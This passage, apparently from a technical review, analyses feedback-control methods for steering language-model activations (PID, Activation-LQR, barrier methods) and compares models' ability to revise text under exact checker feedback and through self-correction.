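The cap on the integral sum seems to stop the loop from reaching its target. In the pitch experiment, the strength settled at about 1.15. The integral term can contribute at most 0.5, because its gain is 0.05 and the sum is capped at 10. The proportional term must supply the other 0.65 or more, and since its gain is 1, the features must have stayed at least 0.65 below their target of 2. The integral term acts here as a fixed boost that gets the features past the cut but doesn't remove the permanent error.

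The results for 40 pieces per condition were mixed. When the aim was to raise the pitch, the controller averaged 72.65 semitones, compared with 72.30 for a constant strength of 3 and 68.79 without steering. Prokopiou and colleagues also computed a damage score, which adds up departures from the training corpus in pitch variety, scale and rhythm. It was 0.45 with the controller and 0.64 with the constant strength, but the 95% intervals overlap. The score also varied widely between runs. In five runs of 20 pieces with the same nominal settings, the controller's score ranged from 0.07 to 3.54.

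Feedback was clearly worse than constant steering at lengthening notes. The controller lengthened them from 8.0 to 18.9 ticks (the model's unit of time) with a damage score of 8.45. A constant strength of 1.0, about the same as the controller's average, lengthened them to 21.2 ticks with a score of 2.89. Prokopiou and colleagues tested whether frequent small changes in strength caused the damage by holding the strength fixed for up to 16 steps at a time, but the music still strayed from its scale just as often. They did not compare the two methods at equal strength for pitch, so feedback's small advantage there may come from weaker steering rather than from feedback itself. They used one model and one collection of orchestral music, and no listeners judged the results.

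## Does measuring the error on each input help?

PID steering takes measurements only during calibration. Activation-LQR, a controller built by Skifstad and colleagues (ICML 2026), measures the strength of a feature at every layer of every forward pass and sizes each correction by the error. It left fewer toxic outputs than stored steering vectors on most of the models they tested. But their experiments don't separate the effect of measuring from other differences between the methods, and their only test of toxicity on a new dataset doesn't include a rival method.

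### How Activation-LQR chooses its corrections

The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is a method from the 1960s for choosing gains. It requires a linear model of the system, so Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by its Jacobian $A_k$, computed at the average activation on benign prompts. If $\delta z_k$ is the deviation from that average at layer $k$, the deviation at the next layer is roughly $A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k$, where $u_k$ is the correction.

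The method also needs a price for errors and a price for corrections. It looks for the corrections that minimise

$$J = \delta z_T^\top Q_T\,\delta z_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\delta z_k^\top Q_k\,\delta z_k + u_k^\top R_k\,u_k\big),$$

where $T$ is the last layer. The matrices $Q$ set the price of a deviation and the matrices $R$ set the price of a correction. Raising $Q$ makes the controller push harder. In the toxicity experiments this lowered toxicity further, but the text soon became repetitive and then incoherent.

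The *Riccati recursion* finds the best gains by working backwards from the last layer. Let $S_k$ be the matrix for which $\delta z_k^\top S_k\,\delta z_k$ is the lowest total cost that a deviation at layer $k$ can cause from there to the end. At the last layer $S_T = Q_T$. For every earlier layer,

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k,$$

$$S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top\big(S_{k+1} - S_{k+1}(S_{k+1}+R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}\big)A_k.$$

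The first line gives the gain $K_k$ that best balances the penalty for correcting now against the penalty for leaving the error to later layers. The second adds the immediate penalty for an error to the penalty that remains after this correction.

With a single number in place of each matrix, $A = 0.9$ and $Q = R = 1$, the last gain is 0.45. The one before it is 0.53, and earlier gains settle at 0.54. Earlier gains are larger because an early correction helps more layers. If the penalty on corrections is ten times larger ($R = 10$), the gain settles at 0.19. A smaller $A$ also lowers the gain, since there is less reason to correct an error that the next layer will shrink anyway. Stored vectors chosen layer by layer don't take these effects into account.

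When the model runs, the correction is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The term in brackets is the measured error, and $K_k v_k$ is the direction computed in advance. The controller is proportional and has no integral term, so a disturbance that recurs at every layer leaves a permanent error.

Skifstad and colleagues list memory as a drawback, since the gains take up 2 GB for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Going by the formula, most of this seems unnecessary. Since $v_k$ is fixed, one can multiply $K_k$ by $v_k$ in advance and store a single vector for each layer. For that model, the vectors take up about half a megabyte in total.

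The target is $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the distance between the average benign and average toxic activations at that layer, and the designer picks $\lambda$. This scales the target to each layer but measures it from zero, not from either average. Suppose the toxic average has a strength of 3 and the benign average a strength of 5. Then $\mu_k = 2$, and $\lambda = 1$ gives a target of 2, which is further from the benign average than the toxic average is. In the toxicity experiments even $\lambda = 0.5$ helped, so the targets there seem to have been on the benign side of the toxic average. But the same $\lambda$ can have different effects for different concepts. When the researchers steered one model toward football and church at the same time with $\lambda = 1$, 61% of its stories involved football and 18% involved church.

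### The bound describes a different controller

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from the benign average, which they call the nominal trajectory:

$$|\delta z_k| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,|\delta z_1| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\Big(|\varepsilon_i| + \frac{L_i}{2}|\delta z_i|^2\Big).$$

Here $\Phi_{k,j}$ is the product of the matrices $A - K$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, so its norm bounds how much of an error at layer $j$ can remain at layer $k$. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is there because passing an average activation through a layer doesn't give exactly the next layer's average. $L_i$ bounds the layer's curvature, which the Jacobian doesn't capture.

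A larger initial deviation loosens the bound twice, once through the first term and again through the squares in the sum. In the one-number case, let $A - K = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $L = 0.2$. The largest deviation the bound allows then develops as follows:

| Layer | Start at 1 | Start at 4 | Start at 6 | Start at 4, curvature doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
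| 2 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 6.60 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3.10 | 7.66 | 8.01 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 2.51 | 9.69 | 16.83 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1.88 | 14.23 | 65.06 |

The bound shrinks if the initial deviation is below 5 and grows if it is above. Doubling the curvature halves that threshold. Inputs from unfamiliar sources are likely to start further from the calibration average, so the guarantee is weakest for these inputs, where it would be most useful.

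A more basic problem is that the theorem covers a different controller from the deployed one. The theorem assumes $u_k = -K_k(z_k - \bar z_k)$, where $\bar z_k$ is the benign average, so its controller feeds back the deviation in every direction. The deployed controller feeds back only the error along $v_k$, so the matrix that governs its deviations is $A_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top$, not $A_k - K_k$.

Suppose every layer multiplies all deviations by 1.1 and the gain is 0.7. The theorem's controller reduces every deviation to 40% of its size at each layer. If $v$ stays the same from layer to layer, the deployed controller makes this reduction only along $v$, and a deviation in any other direction grows about twelvefold over 26 layers. In a real model the layers also mix directions, so an uncorrected deviation can later become an error in the feature itself.

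The deployed controller is still the more sensible of the two, because removing every deviation would also remove the content of the prompt and damage the model. But the theorem's guarantee applies only to the controller that removes every deviation.

The corollary about feature strength bounds $|v_k^\top z_k - \beta_k^*|$, but its proof also assumes that the nominal activation already has the target strength at every layer. Changing $\lambda$ moves the targets without moving the benign average, so at most one value of $\lambda$ can satisfy this assumption, and probably no value satisfies it at every layer. The bound omits the distance between the target strength and the benign average's strength. Even a corrected bound would apply only to what the sensor measures, not to how toxic the text is.

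Skifstad and colleagues checked the theorem on Gemma-2-2B with ten runs, and the bound held at every layer. That test also used the theorem's controller. It estimated $L_i$ as the largest observed value, so the bound holds by construction on any run used for the estimate.

### One set of gains for every prompt

Computing Jacobians is slow, so Activation-LQR computes its gains once and reuses them for every prompt and token. This works only if a layer's response to small changes is similar across inputs. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers computed 50 Jacobians on different prompts and compared them in pairs.

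Their score relies on the singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix by a set of input directions, the output directions they lead to and a stretching factor for each. For two Jacobians $W$ and $X$, using the $m$ strongest directions,

$$\mathrm{sim}_m(W,X) = \frac{\big\|(U_W\Sigma_W)^\top U_X\Sigma_X\big\|_*}{\|\Sigma_W\|_F\,\|\Sigma_X\|_F},$$

where $U$ holds the output directions and $\Sigma$ the stretching factors. The norm in the numerator adds up a matrix's stretching factors, and the norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score lies between 0 and 1. Jacobians from unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and less in the middle. When all the prompts concerned clouds, the score was about 0.5 in the middle layers.

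The formula leaves out the input directions. A Jacobian and its exact negative have the same output directions and stretching factors, so they score 1, although a correction computed for one would have the opposite effect in the other. An exact reversal is unlikely in practice, because each layer adds its changes to a copy of its input, but two layers can also score 1 if they produce the same outputs from quite different inputs. The controller depends on $A_k v_k$, each layer's response to a push along $v_k$, so comparing that vector across prompts would have been a more direct test.

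In an appendix, Skifstad and colleagues repeat the comparison on code, legal text, Japanese and adversarial prompts. The Jacobians were more alike within one kind of text than between two kinds, though some similarity remained between Japanese prompts and code. They also had the controller track the trajectory of a code prompt from a Japanese input. The linear approximation was worse there, which loosened the bound, but they report that the actual tracking stayed stable. They present these results as heat maps and curves, without summary numbers. The results are encouraging for the linear approximation, but the experiments measured how activations move, not what the model writes.

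### Online measurement against stored vectors

Testing whether measuring the error on each input helps requires two controllers that differ only in that respect. The toxicity experiment includes a pair that comes close. PID-AcT, the PID steering method of Nguyen and colleagues, computes its vectors from calibration averages. *Setpoint-PID*, a version that Skifstad and colleagues added as a baseline, runs a PID controller on the feature error measured in the current forward pass, with the same targets as Activation-LQR.

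They ran each method five times on 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of toxic outputs, followed by the perplexity that another model, Mistral 7B, assigned to the generated text. High perplexity usually means the text reads badly.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID-AcT | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40%; 8.9 | 0.18%; 31.9 | 1.50%; 12.7 | 0.04%; 192 | 0.04%; 11.9 |
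| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16%; 9.0 | 0.50%; 8.7 | 0.86%; 8.2 | 0.80%; 11.7 | 0.18%; 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40%; 9.0 | 0.04%; 23.0 | 0.34%; 12.7 | 0.66%; 376 | 0.12%; 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14%; 6.7 | 0.72%; 7.9 | 0.70%; 7.6 | 0.66%; 8.1 | 0.12%; 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26%; 8.3 | 0.78%; 8.0 | 0.96%; 7.9 | 0.20%; 8.8 | 0.14%; 9.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26%; 8.3 | 3.64%; 10.0 | 3.52%; 9.0 | 0.60%; 8.2 | 0.12%; 9.0 |

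Setpoint-PID produced 40 toxic outputs in 5,000 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 43 for PID-AcT, and 33 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 35. These differences could easily be due to chance, and Setpoint-PID had higher perplexity on both models. It produced far fewer toxic outputs than PID-AcT on Gemma-2-9B (10 against 48) and Qwen-2.5-14B (30 against 176). On the two smallest models apart from Gemma-2-2B, Setpoint-PID ruined the text.

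The Qwen-2.5-14B result is weaker evidence for feedback than it appears, because neither PID-AcT nor Mean-AcT had a detectable effect on that model. Inference-Time Intervention, another method that adds fixed vectors, reduced toxicity on the same model to 0.96%, with a perplexity of 8.8. Fixed vectors can therefore work on this model, so the lack of online measurement can't by itself explain why PID-AcT failed.

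Setpoint-PID and PID-AcT differ in more than their measurements. PID-AcT steers toward the average benign activation, while Setpoint-PID steers toward a target strength that the designer can set well above the benign average. Setpoint-PID also corrects one feature rather than the whole difference between two averages. The researchers tuned each method separately and don't state Setpoint-PID's gains. A cleaner test would replace the measured error in Activation-LQR with its average over the calibration prompts and change nothing else.

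Online measurement does better more consistently on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite false beliefs. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Setpoint-PID beat PID-AcT by 9.9 points on Llama-3.2-1B, 3.6 on Qwen-2.5-3B, 15.5 on Gemma-2-9B and 8.2 on Qwen-2.5-14B. The figures for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B can't be used for this comparison, because PID-AcT and another baseline each have the same scores and margins of error on both models, to the second decimal. At least one of the two sets must be a copying error.

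The truthfulness experiment also doesn't test new inputs. The researchers computed their vectors from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and tested on the free-answer version, which contains the same questions. Unless they held some questions out, they computed the vectors partly from the correct answers to the test questions. However, the penalty weights $Q$ and $R$ that worked best for toxicity also worked for truthfulness without retuning.

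The same table casts some doubt on the earlier results for PID steering. In the original experiment, PID-AcT produced fewer toxic outputs than Mean-AcT on both models. In the rerun, Mean-AcT produced fewer on four of the six models, including Gemma-2-2B, one of the original two. On Llama-3-8B, PID-AcT led by only 0.02 points. However, PID-AcT had lower perplexity on all six models, and on two of the small models where Mean-AcT had very low toxicity, its text was badly damaged. The integral and derivative terms may have made the correction gentler in these runs, but they did not reliably make it more effective.

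### What the better gains add

Activation-LQR gave the lowest toxicity on four of the six models and tied for the lowest on a fifth. It also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced toxicity from 5.64% to 1.12%, while Setpoint-PID reduced it to 2.32%.

Skifstad and colleagues call the increase in perplexity minimal, which is fair for the largest models, where it was 9% or less. But perplexity rose by 37% on Gemma-2-2B, the largest increase of any method on that model, and more than doubled on Qwen-2.5-3B. In the truthfulness tests, Qwen-2.5-14B's score rose from 53.2 to 76.3, but its accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell from 78.8% to 71.7%.

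Such damage could pass unnoticed partly because of how the researchers tuned the methods. They used the main score and *Dist* scores, which measure the share of distinct words, pairs or triples in the output, and kept perplexity and MMLU as checks that they did not tune on. Dist scores catch repetition but not gibberish. Setpoint-PID's output on Qwen-2.5-3B had a perplexity of 376, yet its share of distinct word pairs was higher than the unsteered model's.

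Both Activation-LQR and Setpoint-PID measure the error online, so comparing them shows the value of the gains rather than of the measurement. On highly toxic prompts, Setpoint-PID usually left less toxicity than Activation-LQR at the same $\lambda$, up to 1.5, but on most models its text became incoherent at 2. Activation-LQR stayed mostly coherent up to 2.5.

Equal values of $\lambda$ don't make for an equal comparison, though, because Activation-LQR deliberately removes only part of each error. It makes more sense to compare the settings at which both methods leave about the same toxicity. Each cell below gives the share of toxic outputs and the share of distinct word pairs:

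| Model | Unsteered | Setpoint-PID | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.7%; 0.66 | 1.0%; 0.40 | 0.8%; 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.2%; 0.62 | 0.4%; 0.58 | 1.0%; 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.0%; 0.63 | 1.2%; 0.33 | 2.0%; 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.7%; 0.69 | 2.7%; 0.54 | 1.3%; 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.7%; 0.65 | 1.0%; 0.63 | 1.5%; 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.3%; 0.76 | 0.0%; 0.67 | 0.0%; 0.76 |

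Activation-LQR does better on the Llama models and on Qwen-2.5-14B, where it removed all the measured toxicity without reducing variety. The simpler controller does better on both Gemma models. The Jacobians seem to help overall, but less than the comparison at equal $\lambda$ suggests.

### From sentence openings to online comments

One experiment does measure behaviour after a shift. The researchers computed the steering vectors from RealToxicityPrompts, as before, and tested Activation-LQR on the Jigsaw collection of online comments. The shift is in the source and format of the text. The trait and the language stay the same. Each cell gives the value without control, then with it:

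| Model | Toxic outputs, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic outputs, Jigsaw | OOD gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% → 0.04% | 8.42% → 0.06% | 4.02 → 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 7.10% → 0.18% | 2.94 → 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 5.92% → 0.58% | 2.52 → 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 7.18% → 0.24% | 2.04 → 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26% → 0.14% | 3.44% → 0.00% | −0.82 → −0.14 |
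| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 6.76% → 0.00% | 3.50 → −0.12 |

Control lowered the failure rate on the out-of-distribution Jigsaw comments for every model. Five models had failed more often on these comments than on RealToxicityPrompts, and control nearly closed that gap. Control also mostly kept its percentage reduction in failures on Jigsaw. The exception is Qwen-2.5-3B, where it removed 96% of the failures on RealToxicityPrompts but 90% on Jigsaw. Perplexity on the comments rose by 3% to 18%.

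These are good results, but they don't show that feedback produced them, because the only comparison is with the unsteered model. A fixed vector might have transferred just as well between two collections of English text that share the same trait. The shift is also mild compared with a new language or a hostile user, and the appendix on those conditions has no toxicity results.

### Correcting only when a limit is crossed

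Activation-LQR steers each activation toward a target value, $\beta_k^*$, even when the activation is already further toward the benign side. The error is then negative, and the controller pushes the activation back toward toxicity. One alternative is to define a safe region and act only when an activation is outside it.

Cheng and Amo Alonso, who also worked on the story-formality experiment, took this approach in *LiSeCo* (2024). They learn from examples which activations count as safe and compute the correction with a formula that depends on the current activation. If the safe region is $w^\top z \le c$, for a learned direction $w$ and limit $c$, the smallest correction that brings an activation into it is

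$$u = -\max(0,\; w^\top z - c)\,\frac{w}{|w|^2}.$$

If the limit is 4, the method moves an activation with $w^\top z = 7$ just far enough to reach 4 and leaves one with $w^\top z = 3$ unchanged. Cheng and Amo Alonso applied it to toxicity, sentiment and the language of the output.

The guarantee that the activation lands in the safe region is algebraic, so unlike a statistical guarantee, it holds for any input, however unfamiliar. But it doesn't ensure that the region still corresponds to harmless text on such inputs. Skifstad and colleagues object that *LiSeCo* treats each layer separately and so makes larger changes than necessary. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't include *LiSeCo*.

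Barrier methods add a rule about how quickly the state may approach the edge of the safe region. A *barrier function* $h(z)$ is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller makes the smallest correction that keeps

$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(z_k),$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a state at $h = 4$ may fall to 2 and then to 1, but it can never cross zero. A state that starts outside at −4 must rise to at least −2 and then to at least −1. It gets closer to safety at every step, but the rule doesn't require it to arrive within any fixed number of layers. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies learned barriers to the safety of language models.

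The baselines in the toxicity experiment included ODESteer, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2026 and Skifstad and colleagues class as a barrier method. It left between 0.36% and 1.02% toxic outputs on the six models and, unlike Setpoint-PID, never ruined the text. Activation-LQR left fewer toxic outputs on all six models and had lower perplexity on four. ODESteer kept the text more readable on Qwen-2.5-3B, where its perplexity was 11.5, about half that of Activation-LQR. On Llama-3-8B, ODESteer reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 58.6%, while accuracy with Activation-LQR was 67.1%.

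## Can a model correct its text when the feedback is exact?

An activation controller's sensor may misread an unfamiliar input, but a program that counts words won't. If a model still can't correct its text when such a program reports every error, the fault is in the model's response, not the sensor. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models this way. The two strongest corrected nearly everything within eight revisions, while the weakest corrected hardly anything.

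### Nineteen models and a checker

Each model wrote texts under three kinds of constraint, with 480 tasks of each kind. In exact-length tasks, the text had to have a precise number of words, between 10 and 500, and include a few given words or phrases. Lexical tasks required certain words to appear, to be at given positions or to end given sentences. Compositional tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence.

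After every draft, a program listed all remaining violations, including how many words the model still had to add or delete. The model received this list along with its earlier drafts and could revise up to eight times. The same program decided whether the final text passed. Every lexical and compositional task is solvable, because each came with a human-written text that passes the check.

The table shows the percentage of tasks passed with the first draft, then after up to eight revisions:

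| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 |
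| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 → 15.6 | 28.3 → 43.3 | 40.6 → 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

The exact-length column shows the effect of revision most clearly, because even the best models almost never hit the word count on the first draft. GPT-5.6 Sol started at 5.2%, so nearly all of its final 99.6% came from revising. The compositional column is much less informative about revision by the strong models, since most of their first drafts already passed.

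Model size predicts these results poorly. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters, and had a slightly higher mean than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

A model that writes better first drafts has less to correct, so Jiang and colleagues also gave different models the same first drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama passed 76% of the tasks, Gemma 2 9B 34%, Qwen3 14B 17% and GLM-4 9B 13%. When Llama started from the other three models' drafts, it passed 81% to 85% of the tasks, while the models that had written those drafts passed 8% to 25%. The gaps between models therefore don't come from the quality of the first draft.

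### From the requested change to the actual change

For exact-length tasks, one can plot what a model does against what the checker asks for. Let $d_t$ be the error of draft $t$, meaning its word count minus the target. The checker requests a change of $c = -d_t$ words. A model's *response curve* $g(c)$ is the median change it actually makes when asked for $c$. If the model always followed this curve, the next error would be

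$$d_{t+1} = d_t + g(-d_t).$$

A model that makes a fixed share $r$ of the requested change has $g(c) = rc$, so each revision multiplies the error by $1 - r$. This is the one-number loop from the section on stability, and it settles if $r$ is between 0 and 2. The table follows three invented models from a draft that is 20 words too long, rounding to whole words:

| Response | Error in successive drafts | Outcome |
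|---|---|---|
| makes 80% of the requested change | 20, 4, 1, 0 | reaches the target |
| makes 220% of the requested change | 20, −24, 29, −35, 42 | swings ever wider |
| makes 80% of requests above five words, ignores smaller ones | 20, 4, 4, 4 | stays four words too long |

The last model has a *dead zone*, a range of errors to which it doesn't respond. Its loop is Lyapunov stable, like the marble on a flat table, but it can never reach an exact target from inside that range. The checker reports only the present error, so the model keeps getting the same small request and not responding to it. An engineer who knew the curve could ask for a larger cut than necessary, but the feedback would then be inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

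The curves of ten models were measured by holding a text fixed and changing only the target, so that the checker's feedback was to add or remove 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a wide dead zone: its median change was zero for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when asked to shorten a text but added too little when asked to lengthen it.

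Training a model to follow instructions changed its curve, but not always for the better. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction in 31% of revisions before this training and 90% after. Qwen3 8B made the error larger in 47% of revisions before training and 14% after, but it left the word count unchanged more often, in 50% of revisions, up from 36%.

A model can have a good median curve and still often miss an exact length. Gemma 2 9B followed requests fairly closely in both directions, yet it passed only 30% of the exact-length tasks, compared with 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. This may be partly because a median doesn't show the scatter around it. If a model's revisions landed anywhere within ten words of the target with equal probability, its median curve would be perfect, but each revision would have only a 1 in 21 chance of hitting the exact count, and the chance of hitting it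 within eight revisions would be about 32%.

### Do the curves hold on new texts?

Jiang and colleagues measured each curve on 24 texts and again on 48 others. The rank correlation between the two curves was above 0.85 for all ten models, so the response seems to depend on the model rather than the particular text. This generalisation is modest, because both sets of texts came from the same pool of tasks and the checker used the same kind of report. Bad responses replicated too. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a correlation of 1, with nine of its twelve medians at zero in both sets.

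A harder test was to predict the changes that nine models made during the full runs, when they were revising their own drafts with the earlier dialogue in view. Each model's own curve missed the actual change by 15.5 words on average, a small but real improvement over the 17.5 words for a single curve shared by all models. Predicting no change would have missed by 16.2 words on average, and for six of the nine models this prediction beat the model's own curve. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own curve did worse than both the shared curve and the prediction of no change. A curve measured in single revisions thus replicates on similar texts but does little to predict changes in a longer exchange.

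Success also depended on format, even though the feedback was exact in every case. On 60 of the tasks, Llama 3.1 8B passed 83% with the standard wording of the feedback report, 77% with a shorter version and 65% with a more structured one. It did better than Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B with all three wordings. Replacing Llama's usual chat format with plain text caused a larger drop, from 79% to 48% on exact-length tasks.

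### Drafts that repeat

Models that failed usually repeated themselves. Two drafts were identical in 85% of the failed exact-length runs, 79% of the failed lexical runs and 90% of the failed compositional runs. The last three drafts were identical in about half of the failed lexical runs and 71% of the failed compositional ones. In these runs, the loop had reached a fixed point at a text the checker had just rejected.

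Runs with repeated drafts were less likely to succeed later. Jiang and colleagues analysed exact-length runs that hadn't succeeded by the fourth revision, adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other factors. If every draft so far had been a repeat, the odds of success in the remaining revisions were about 5% of the odds for a run without repeats. Extra revisions didn't help much either. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs up to revision 32, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

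A model might repeat a draft because it copies earlier drafts in the dialogue. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took 83 repeated drafts by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 by GLM-4 9B, and deleted everything from the dialogue except the task, the current draft and the current report. The chance of writing something new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose far less, from 11% to 22% for Llama and from 3% to 8% for GLM.

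In 868 further cases with three other models, deleting the dialogue changed the chance of a new draft by −61 to +36 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Some of the negative results are an artefact, because when a model had repeated its first draft, deleting the dialogue recreated the prompt that had produced the repetition. Leaving out such cases changed Qwen3 14B's result on one task from −32 to +13 points. Final success hardly changed in most of these comparisons.

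So the state of this loop includes the whole dialogue, and a controller given only the latest draft and its error lacks part of that state.

### A correction or just another attempt?

A model that revises its text eight times has eight more chances to pass, so some of its successes may not be due to the feedback. The natural baseline is repeated sampling, in which the model writes several independent drafts and the checker picks one that passes. Jiang and colleagues report that Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) compared revision with repeated sampling on arithmetic, graph colouring and planning problems, using correct feedback at several levels of detail.

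The exact-feedback study has no such baseline, but its first-draft results allow a rough estimate. If independent drafts pass with an average probability of $p$, nine of them will contain a passing draft in at most

$$1 - (1-p)^9$$

of the tasks. (The true figure is lower if some tasks are harder than others.) For exact length, this ceiling is 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, far below the 99.6% and 79.4% that they achieved. These models clearly used the feedback. For Qwen3 14B the ceiling is 19%, and it achieved 15.6%, so it might have done as well by starting afresh each time. On lexical tasks, where first drafts often pass, the ceiling for Llama is 97% and the comparison settles nothing. The estimate also assumes that sampled drafts pass as often as the first drafts did, although the smaller models wrote those without random sampling. (Fair comparisons at equal computing cost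 come up again in the section on evidence.)

### Rejecting edits that make things worse

A designer can prevent overcorrection without changing the model by discarding any revision that increases the error. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for reading passages at five levels of difficulty. A program computes a passage's school grade as the average of four readability formulas and compares it with a target band, such as grades 8 to 10. If the passage is outside the band, the model replaces words or restructures sentences. The program keeps the edit only if it brings the grade closer to the centre of the band and preserves enough of the names, numbers and keywords in the source. It stops after five rounds.

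Under this rule, the distance from the centre of the band can't grow, however badly the model responds. The model that makes 220% of every requested change would stay where it started instead of overshooting by more each time. Dead zones remain a problem because the rule can't produce a good edit.

Zhou and colleagues report that the loop reached the band in 92.5% to 98.8% of 240 runs, while a single prompt without the loop reached it in 21.1% to 31.6% of 114 runs. But with the single prompt, models wrote a new passage from a topic, whereas in the loop they adapted an existing one. Some of the existing passages may already have been in the band, and the paper doesn't say how many. The sets of models also differed, although the two models tested in both conditions improved just as sharply. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop.

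The study also lacks an open-loop comparison. With a single prompt, all three models wrote passages that were too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the other three, by up to 11.6 grades. Because the errors were regular, a fixed adjustment to the requested level, worked out in advance, might have removed much of the error. The researchers already made a similar adjustment for length, asking for up to 40% more words than they wanted because the models tended to write too little.

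The evaluation is also limited, because the loop edits each passage until a formula gives the right value and the evaluation uses the same formula. Nobody checked whether people found the passages easier or harder to read. The test for preserved content does not detect changed facts. Zhou and colleagues point out that an edit that turned "increased by 20 percent" into "decreased by 20 percent" would pass.

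### When the model checks itself

No program can check most answers exactly, so developers often ask the model to find its own mistakes. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that self-correction works well where reliable outside feedback exists. It found no earlier study in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using feedback from a prompted model.

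A simple model explains how self-correction can do harm. Suppose each round of revision fixes a wrong answer with probability $a$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. If $p_t$ is the share of right answers after $t$ rounds, then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-b)\,p_t + a\,(1-p_t) = a + (1-a-b)\,p_t.$$

Accuracy stops changing when $p_{t+1} = p_t$, which gives

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from this limit by $1-a-b$:

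$$p_t = p^* + (1-a-b)^t\,(p_0 - p^*).$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, accuracy approaches 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% and then 69%, while a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 86%. Revision helps only if the starting accuracy is below $a/(a+b)$. The loop is stable in both cases, since $1-a-b$ lies between −1 and 1 for all but the most extreme values of $a$ and $b$.

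In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this equation and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round of revision, and the resulting curves closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They call $a/(a+b)$ an upper bound, but accuracy that starts above it falls towards it. In their experiments, the model saw only its latest answer in each round, which helps to justify using the same probabilities every time.

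The assumption of constant probabilities fails in the exact-feedback study. The loop stops as soon as a text passes, so $b = 0$, and with constant probabilities accuracy would approach 100%. On lexical tasks, Qwen3 14B's first revision fixed 9.6% of its failed drafts. At that rate, 68% of the tasks would have passed after eight revisions, but only 43% did, and the last revision fixed less than 0.5% of the remaining failures. The model fixes the easy tasks early and may have almost no chance of fixing the rest.

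Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, turn the same equation into a rule for when to revise. In the notation used here, one should continue only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p},$$

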